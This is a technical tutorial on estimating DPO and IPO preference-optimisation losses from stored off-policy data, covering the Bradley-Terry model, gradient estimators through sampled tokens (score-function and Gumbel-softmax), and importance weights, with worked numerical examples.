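# Off-policy estimation of preference-optimisation losses with importance weights

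## Preference data, response probabilities and the losses trained on them

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A human or machine judge reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like it. Collecting new comparisons takes money and time, which is a reason to train on a stored set. The stored responses came from an earlier model or a different one, and the response distribution of the model being trained moves away from theirs as it learns. Off-policy estimation computes an average over one distribution from samples of another. Its standard tool is the importance weight, the ratio of a response's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the model that generated it.

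### Tokens and policies

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampler picks one token, and the loop repeats until an end marker comes up. Reinforcement learning has the word *policy* for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. If the whole response counts as the action, a language model is a policy $\pi$: for each prompt $x$ it gives a probability distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ over token sequences. The probability of a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of its token probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

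$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end marker. If the model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Software adds the natural logarithms of the token probabilities instead, which gives −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. Logarithms are hard to avoid for longer text because the product becomes very small. For 200 tokens with probability 0.8 each, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

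### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). To learn from such pairs one needs some assumption about where the labels come from, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, the reward, and that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

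$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than a consistent ranking. If response A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model requires A to beat C 88% of the time. A judge who prefers A to C only 73% of the time still ranks the responses consistently, but no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that preferences fit the model exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every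 triangle of responses. When preferences violate this condition, a larger network does not help, because no set of scores can fit them.

### The DPO loss

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, with $\theta$ its parameters, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen model that serves as a point of comparison. The log-ratio of a response is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is positive where training has made the response likelier than it is under the frozen model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses from the first of the two policies:

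$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over whatever its subscript specifies. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. For example, with two possible responses, a current policy of (0.8, 0.2) and a frozen policy of (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.193, but swapping the policies makes it 0.223.

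In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to the pairs, then search for the policy with the highest average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the frozen model. That problem has an exact solution, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the solution round. Solving it for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the reward model drops out of the procedure. What remains is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss:

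$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta\big)\big], \qquad h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of stored pairs, and $h_\theta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. In November 2026, *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still called this objective the foundation of modern preference alignment methods.

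Here is one pair with made-up log-probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$:

| Response | Log-probability, policy in training | Log-probability, frozen model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −40 | −42 | +2 |
| Rejected | −39 | −38 | −1 |

The gap is 2 − (−1) = 3, so $\beta h_\theta = 0.3$, $\sigma(0.3) = 0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 = 0.554$. Before training, when the two models agreed, the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$. It has therefore fallen, although the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. If both of the policy's log-probabilities are then lowered by 5, both responses become less likely than they were under the frozen model, but the gap is still 3 and the loss is unchanged. The loss for a single pair does not determine where the lost probability goes, and it may go to responses that no judge has seen.

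### The IPO loss

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) found a different weakness in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If every label favours the same response, Bradley-Terry can match the labels only with an infinite score difference, and the DPO optimum then gives the other response zero probability whatever the value of $\beta$. Labels can easily be unanimous in a small dataset, where a response that wins 80% of the time may well win all of its two or three recorded comparisons.

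Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\tau > 0$ plays the part of $\beta$. The target comes from entering each pair twice, once in each order, with a target gap of $1/\tau$ for the winner over the loser and 0 for the reverse; the average of the two is $1/(2\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the pair in the table, with its gap of 3, has a loss of 4. A gap of 7 costs just as much. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while IPO's rises again past the target. In the two-response case with a unanimous judge and a uniform starting policy, IPO settles on a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$ for the winner: 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$.

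Other papers write the IPO loss as $(\beta h_\theta - 1)^2$. This is the same loss with $\beta = 2\tau$, up to a constant factor, so setting $\beta$ and $\tau$ to the same number gives different strengths of regularisation. The DPO and IPO losses are both functions $\ell(h_\theta)$ of the gap, and most of what follows requires only this property.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Data are on-policy if the responses were sampled from the current version of the policy being trained, and off-policy if they came from anything else, including an earlier version of the same model. Usage varies, and *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) counts a response as on-policy if the frozen model gives it more than some small probability. Under that definition, a response qualifies if the frozen model could have generated it, even if the current policy did not.

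Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the stored responses. Ordinary DPO and IPO average $\ell(h_\theta)$ over pairs from $\mu$. The on-policy loss averages the same quantity over pairs from $\pi_\theta$, with a judge to label them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\ell(h_\theta)\big].$$

If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the data cover every response and the policy can represent any distribution, then the DPO optimum is the RLHF solution above, which does not depend on $\mu$, the distribution that generated the pairs. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the choice of $\mu$ can affect the result.

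The IPO optimum depends on $\mu$. It is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(p(y \succ \mu)/\tau)$, where $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. If $\mu$ is uniform over the three, every response wins half its comparisons and training leaves the policy where it started. If the preferences stay the same but $\mu$ produces B 80% of the time and the others 10% each, A wins 78% of its comparisons and C wins 22%, so training favours A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved more general results, including that even for some transitive preferences, the choice of $\mu$ can put the best response at almost any rank.

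*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) assumes that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, and derives an optimal DPO policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$. This result does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

### Over-optimisation and the gold-reward test

A training objective only approximates what people want, and optimising it too hard tends to reduce true quality even as the objective keeps improving. This is called over-optimisation. Measuring it with human judges would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs with the gold model and reserved 10% for validation. They then trained smaller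 proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels, optimised policies against these proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. As the KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It reports that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Under this law, the useful divergence grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many labels increase it rather little.

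DPO and IPO over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation models of three sizes at seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Under weak regularisation, they often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with the IPO loss was a partial exception, with little or no decline. For DPO, the loss and the accuracy on held-out pairs were poor predictors of the win rate, so a developer cannot find the peak by watching the training curves.

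In the gold-reward version of the test for DPO-like losses, the same gold model labels the training pairs and later judges the trained policy's responses. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but it also makes the test easier than real conditions, where the final judge may not share the preferences in the training data. The gold model also misjudges some responses, and a win rate based on its judgements can't reveal those errors.

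### Three jobs under the name "reference policy"

In the literature, "reference policy" can mean the anchor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside $h_\theta$, the denominator of an importance weight, or the model that generated the stored responses. Often one model fills all three roles. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), for example, use a single $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ throughout *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues distinguish $\mu$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in their formulas, but in their text they introduce $\mu$ as the behaviour policy and, a sentence later, say that the responses come from "the reference policy".

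The original DPO recipe samples response pairs from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When the training data is a public dataset and the model that generated it is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute to the chosen responses. The substitute can serve as the reference model in the DPO loss, but it did not generate the data, so an importance weight with its probabilities in the denominator corrects for the wrong distribution.

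Reinforcement learning has direct evidence that the confusion does damage. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, the "old policy" is both a denominator and an anchor. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separated the two roles and trained on deliberately outdated data in 16 video-game environments. With a recent policy in the denominator, training became unstable after even a short delay. With the policy that generated the data in both roles, learning slowed at short delays, though the extra stability helped when the data were very old. With that policy in the denominator and a recent policy as the anchor, performance held up until the data were about eight rounds old. These experiments used games, not preference losses, but the argument about the denominator is purely arithmetic and carries over. *Efficient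 Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces* (2024) describes a method that stores each action's log-probability when the action is sampled, so the old model doesn't have to be kept.

Since the correct denominator is always the writer, two names are enough for the three jobs, plus one for the model in training:

| Name | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | $\pi_\theta$ | The model in training |
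| Reference policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | The anchor inside the loss, and nothing else |
| Generating policy | $\mu$ | The model that wrote the stored responses, and so the denominator of any importance weight |

In the simplest case, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu$ are the same model, but they can differ if a developer replaces one with a recent copy of the current policy and leaves the other alone. The DPO paper uses "importance weight" in a different sense, for the factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ in its gradient. This factor is larger for pairs that the policy orders wrongly, and it does not correct for where the responses came from.

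A developer with a stored dataset has labelled pairs from $\mu$. The on-policy loss is an average over pairs from $\pi_\theta$, but nobody has sampled or labelled those pairs. The problem is to estimate this loss from the stored pairs.

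## Why gradients cannot pass through sampled tokens

If a developer drew and labelled fresh pairs from $\pi_\theta$ at every training step, the average of their losses would estimate the on-policy loss. But training needs the gradient of that loss, the rate at which it changes with each parameter. Backpropagation computes gradients by applying the chain rule backwards through every operation between the parameters and the loss. With fresh samples, one of those operations is the random choice of a token, and the chain rule cannot be applied to it.

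### Where backpropagation stops

A language model writes a token in four steps:

1. The network computes a logit, a real number $z_i$, for every token $i$ in the vocabulary.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
3. The sampler draws one token at random with these probabilities.
4. The token's integer index goes back into the network as input for the next token, and at the end the judge reads the whole sequence.

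The logits and probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters, but the sampled token's integer ID changes only in jumps. For example, suppose a policy writes a single token, *a* or *b*, with one logit $z = 0.405$, so that $\pi(a) = \sigma(z) = 0.6$. Token *a* has a loss of 1 and token *b* a loss of 3. The sampler draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputs *a* if $u$ is below 0.6, so $u = 0.35$ gives *a*. If the logit rises until the probability of *a* is 0.601, the same $u$ still gives *a* and the loss is still 1, so the derivative of the sampled loss is 0. The derivative is undefined only when $u$ exactly equals the probability, because the output jumps there. Samplers can also pick the token with the largest noisy score. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) notes that the derivative of this operation is also 0, except where the winning token changes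 and the derivative is undefined.

The average loss does respond to the logit:

$$L(z) = 1\cdot\sigma(z) + 3\,(1-\sigma(z)) = 3 - 2\sigma(z) = 1.8, \qquad \frac{dL}{dz} = -2\,\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z)) = -0.48.$$

Raising the probability from 0.600 to 0.601 changes the output for one value of $u$ in a thousand. In those cases the loss drops by 2, so the average loss drops by 0.002. Derivatives taken draw by draw miss these jumps. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, state that one may swap the derivative and the average only if the sampled loss is continuous in the parameter for every value of the noise. That condition fails here, so automatic differentiation of the sampled loss returns 0, however many samples the developer averages.

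### Fixed data and fresh samples

Ordinary DPO also trains on sampled tokens, but the sampling happened before training began. The stored integers only determine which log-probabilities to add up, and for a fixed token the log-probability is a smooth function of the logits. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ does not depend on $\theta$ either, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h_\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(h_\theta)],$$

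and backpropagation gives the right answer whichever model wrote the responses. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this among DPO's advantages. It has a price, which *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes: the loss evaluates the policy only on stored responses, so it is flat with respect to what the policy does elsewhere.

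The on-policy loss depends on $\theta$ through both the gap $h_\theta$ for each pair and how often each pair is sampled. Backpropagation accounts only for the dependence through the gap.

### The score-function estimator

To recover the missing part, write the average as a sum over all possible responses. For now let the loss $f(y)$ of each response be a fixed number, and leave out the prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) f(y) = \sum_y f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y).$$

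With two tokens one can simply compute this sum, and Maddison and colleagues advise doing so whenever it is feasible. For 64-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000 it has about $10^{288}$ terms. Sampling doesn't help yet, because the sum is not an average over $\pi_\theta$: its terms contain $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$ where an average would have $\pi_\theta(y)$. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which is the derivative of a logarithm rearranged, puts the probability back:

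$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the score, and the estimator that averages loss times score over samples is the score-function estimator. It needs the value of the loss and no derivative of it. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to neural networks under the name REINFORCE and proved that its average update follows the true gradient. One of Williams's examples is a unit with two outputs and a sigmoid, which is the two-token policy. Its score is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ for *a* and $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$ for *b*:

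| Token drawn | Probability | Loss | Score | Loss × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *b* | 0.4 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.8 |

The average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.8 = −0.48, as it should be.

A preference loss is not a fixed number for each response, since $h_\theta$ also moves with the parameters. Schulman and colleagues give the general formula, which has a term for each place where the parameter appears. For pairs of responses it becomes

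$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(h_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where both averages run over pairs from the current policy. A training loop that draws fresh pairs, has them labelled and then applies the ordinary DPO update computes only the first term. That may be a sensible way to train, but it does not follow the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}$. The second term makes low-loss pairs more frequent. For DPO those are pairs that the policy already orders as the judge does, by a wide margin, and neither response in such a pair has to be good.

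Leaving out the score term can remove the whole gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) examines language-model training code that estimates the KL divergence from samples and differentiates the estimate. If the estimate is the plain log-ratio, the resulting gradient averages zero. For the two-token policy with a uniform reference policy, differentiating the log-ratio gives 0.4 for *a* and −0.6 for *b*, which average to 0 under the policy, while the true gradient of the divergence is 0.24 × 0.405 = 0.097. In a test with 100 possible outputs, training to reduce the divergence this way increased it, probably because the updates were random drift. In another experiment, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, a penalty implemented this way did not restrain the policy at any strength. Such code runs without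 an error message, so a developer may not notice the problem.

The usual remedy is a surrogate loss, an expression whose only purpose is to have the right gradient. Writing $\mathrm{sg}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that the software treats as a constant, the surrogate for one pair is

$$\ell(h_\theta) + \mathrm{sg}\big[\ell(h_\theta)\big]\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big).$$

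Ordinary backpropagation on this expression produces both terms of the gradient.

### Noise and baselines

Individual estimates can be very poor even when their average is correct. In the example, 60% of draws return +0.4, and a training step that follows such an estimate makes *a* less likely, although *a* is the better token. The rarer but larger estimates from *b* have to outweigh these. The standard deviation of a single estimate is 1.08, more than twice the size of the gradient, so it takes about 500 draws to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient.

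Much of this noise comes from the overall level of the losses, which contains no information about which token is better. If both losses rise by 100, the true gradient is still −0.48, but the standard deviation of an estimate grows to about 50. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the loss before multiplying by the score. This leaves the average alone because the scores average to zero:

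$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The argument requires that $b$ does not depend on the sampled response. With the average loss of 1.8 as the baseline, the two possible estimates are −0.32 and −0.72. Both now have the right sign, the standard deviation falls to 0.20, and 17 draws give the precision that previously took 500. The best baseline here is 2.2, which removes the noise completely because the estimate is exactly −0.48 for either token. Complete removal is peculiar to a policy with two outputs and one parameter.

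Developers don't know the average loss, so they estimate it. Tang and Munos use a leave-one-out baseline, the mean over the other samples in the batch, which does not depend on the sample being scored. Adding this baseline sped up learning when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence. Many current systems for training on verifiable tasks score each response relative to a group of responses to the same prompt. Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) train this way in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, and caution that normalising rewards within a group can change the expected update, so it is not just a baseline.

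Even with a baseline, longer responses give noisier gradient estimates, because the score of a response is the sum of its tokens' scores and each of them adds variance. For a policy that draws 200 tokens independently from the same logit, the standard deviation of the total score is about 14 times that for one token. The estimator multiplies the whole sum by a single loss, so a good sentence in a losing response is multiplied by the same loss as the mistake that made it lose. For the KL divergence, which is a sum of per-token costs, Tang and Munos reduce the noise further by dropping the products of a token's score with costs from earlier tokens. This doesn't work for a preference loss, because $\ell(h_\theta)$ is one number for the whole pair and doesn't split into per-token costs.

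### Relaxing the draw

Another approach replaces the draw with something smooth. Two papers from November 2016 arrived at it independently, that of Maddison and colleagues and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Both start from an exact way of sampling. Draw a uniform number $u_i$ for every token, turn it into Gumbel noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, and output the token with the largest $z_i + g_i$. Each token then wins with exactly its softmax probability. The randomness now sits in $g$, which does not depend on the parameters, and the only obstacle left is the choice of the largest value. Gumbel-softmax replaces that choice with a softmax at temperature $\lambda$:

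$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\lambda\big)}.$$

The result $\tilde{y}$ is a blend of tokens, for instance 0.9 of *a* and 0.1 of *b*. As the temperature $\lambda$ approaches 0, the blends turn into single tokens, and at high temperatures they all approach an even mixture. Because $\tilde{y}$ is a smooth function of the logits, backpropagation works again if the loss accepts blends.

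However, this gradient is for a different problem, in which the policy outputs blends of tokens. Suppose the loss of a blend in the two-token example is the weighted average of 1 and 3. At $\lambda = 1$ the relaxed gradient averages −0.33, which is about a third too small in magnitude. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it averages −0.477, which is nearly right, but the estimate is noisy again, with most draws close to zero and a few large values.

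| Estimator in the two-token example | Average | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|
| Naive automatic differentiation | 0 | 0 |
| Score function, no baseline | −0.48 | 1.08 |
| Score function, baseline 1.8 | −0.48 | 0.20 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\lambda = 1$ | −0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\lambda = 0.1$ | −0.48 | 1.17 |

Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and lower it during training, though not to zero.

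Some losses cannot accept a blend at all. The straight-through version of the method passes on a single token and uses the blend only for the gradient:

$$y_{\text{ST}} = \mathrm{onehot}\big(\arg\max_i \tilde{y}_i\big) + \tilde{y} - \mathrm{sg}[\tilde{y}].$$

The last two terms cancel in value, so the loss comes from a real token, but only the middle term has a derivative. Backpropagation therefore treats the token as if it had moved smoothly when the logits changed. The resulting gradient is generally biased even when the loss values are exact, because the estimator also needs the slope of the loss at the token. Exact values do not determine that slope, since infinitely many smooth functions equal 1 at *a* and 3 at *b* but have different slopes at those points.

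The relaxations did well on small problems. Jang and colleagues trained a network with 20 random variables of 10 values each to complete handwritten digits. The test loss was 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, 59.7 with its straight-through version and 73.1 with the score function. Maddison and colleagues compared their relaxation with VIMCO, a score-function method that builds its baselines from the other samples, and found that each did better in some comparisons. Part of the gap in Jang and colleagues' results may therefore come from weak baselines. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion Models* introduces a newer, diffusion-based family of relaxations that includes the straight-through estimator as a special case.

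### Blended text and the judge

Relaxation is harder for language models than for digits. Each token is an input to all later ones, so a relaxed response feeds a blend back into the network at every step, and the gradient has to pass back through the entire generation. Over that many steps, it can explode. The blends also need much more memory, since 200 of them over a vocabulary of 32,000 contain 6.4 million numbers, while ordinary text of the same length needs 200 integers. Choosing a temperature is also harder. Maddison and colleagues prove that the relaxed distribution has no peak among the blends if the temperature $\lambda$ is at most $1/(n-1)$ for $n$ tokens. This bound is 1 for two tokens but about 0.00003 for 32,000, far below any temperature that anyone uses.

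*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used relaxed gradients to train a 4-billion-parameter model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. Responses had at most 64 tokens, training lasted 250 steps, and each blend covered only the 256 most likely tokens. On held-out prompts, the straight-through version reached an average reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE, 0.510 for PPO and 0.590 for plain Gumbel-softmax. The plain version was unstable, with gradient norms that sometimes passed 200. The straight-through gradients varied far less than REINFORCE's, but the two-token example at $\lambda = 0.1$ is a counterexample to Nel's proposition that relaxed gradients never have the higher variance.

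The rewards are also hard to compare. The straight-through policy ended at a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from the reference policy, while the REINFORCE policy stayed near zero. A policy that moves further from the reference will often score higher on the reward model it trains against, and the gold-reward experiments showed that true quality can fall at the same time. The straight-through result is promising for short text scored by a simple classifier, but those experiments did not test longer responses.

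Relaxation needs a derivative of the judgement with respect to the text, which is available from a neural reward model but not from a human. Even a neural judge may have a different vocabulary from the policy, in which case a blend of the policy's tokens is not a valid input. Nel avoided this by giving both models the same vocabulary, while *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026), which sends relaxed responses to a safety judge, has to handle the mismatch explicitly. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a problem that remains even when the vocabularies match. If the reward model receives blends, its scores are unreliable, and if it receives real tokens while the gradient goes through the blends, the gradient is inaccurate. The paper measures the second error as the distance between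 the two inputs, which is small only where the policy is nearly certain of the token.

DPO and IPO add another difficulty because the gap $h_\theta$ contains the log-probability of the sampled response, and a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to blends of tokens. Maddison and colleagues had the same problem with objectives that contain a KL divergence, because the formula was no longer a divergence when a blend replaced the token. They used the density of the relaxed distribution instead, which changes the objective again.

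Researchers have used relaxed sampling where these conditions are milder. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) trains a speech model through a network that takes the model's speech tokens directly as input. The generator in *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation* (2026) produces its whole output in one step, so gradients don't have to pass through a long chain of sampled tokens. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) uses reward gradients to revise the logits of a draft answer without changing the model's parameters. The model in *SofT-GRPO* (2025) is designed to reason in blended tokens, so the blends are not an approximation of discrete tokens.

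For preference losses on ordinary text, the score function is more practical because it works with any judge that can return a label. Schulman and colleagues give a second form of its surrogate loss, which replaces $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ with the ratio of $\pi_\theta(y)$ to the probability recorded when $y$ was sampled. The software holds that recorded probability constant. At the moment of sampling, the ratio is 1 and its gradient is the score, so the two forms have the same gradient. Once the parameters change, the ratio is no longer 1 and becomes an importance weight.

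## The preference loss rewritten with importance weights

Stored data can give an average over the current policy if each stored loss has the right weight. For a single response with loss $f(y)$, multiply and divide every term of the average by $\mu(y)$, its probability under the generating policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)\,f(y)], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

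In the two-token example, the current policy generates *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4, and the losses are 1 for *a* and 3 for *b*. An earlier model generated the stored tokens, half of them *a* and half *b*. Their unweighted average loss is 2, which is the earlier model's loss. The importance weights are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for *a* and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for *b*, so the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.8, which is the current policy's loss.

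The weights also solve the gradient problem, because they vary smoothly with the logit even though the stored tokens stay fixed. Their derivatives are 0.24/0.5 = 0.48 for *a* and −0.48 for *b*, so the derivative of the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.48 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.48 × 3 = −0.48, which is the true gradient.

### Stored pairs

A record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses and the judge's label $c$. Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability of the prompt and $p(c \mid x, y, y')$ the probability that the judge gives this label. The weight for the whole record is its probability with the current policy as the writer, divided by its probability with the generating policy as the writer:

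$$\frac{\rho(x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\,p(c \mid x,y,y')}{\rho(x)\,\mu(y \mid x)\,\mu(y' \mid x)\,p(c \mid x,y,y')} = w(y)\,w(y') = W(y,y').$$

The prompt distribution and the label probability cancel, which leaves the pair weight $W$. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same cancellation to reweight the data for a reward model. A developer could not write down either factor, since one describes what users ask and the other describes the judge's taste. The labels may be noisy, and the preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. The on-policy loss is then

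$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,W(y_w, y_l)\;\ell(h_\theta)\,\big].$$

Nguyen and colleagues train on this loss with the reference policy as the generating policy. They call the method IS-DAAs, for importance-sampling direct alignment algorithms, and its DPO version IS-DPO. They state in the first half of their Theorem 1 that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the on-policy loss, so its average over all datasets that $\mu$ could have produced equals the on-policy loss. The estimate from one dataset can still be far off if the weights vary a lot.

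If the frozen model also generated the pair, the logarithm of the pair weight is the sum of the two log-ratios, whereas the DPO loss depends only on their difference. In the earlier DPO example, the log-ratios were +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, so the difference is 3, the sum is 1, and the weight is $e^1 = 2.72$. Lowering both of the policy's log-probabilities by 5 leaves the loss unchanged, as before, but reduces the weight to $e^{-9} = 0.00012$. The pair then has almost no influence on a weighted loss, because the current policy would almost never generate it.

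### What the identity requires

The generating policy must give positive probability to every response that the current policy can produce. If the stored data contained only *a*, its weight would be 0.6/1 and the weighted average would be 0.6, because the 0.4 × 3 from *b* is missing. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a softmax never outputs an exact zero, so language models satisfy this condition automatically. Many samplers, however, discard the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some responses zero probability. Even without truncation, a response with probability $10^{-20}$ satisfies the condition but will almost certainly not appear in a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

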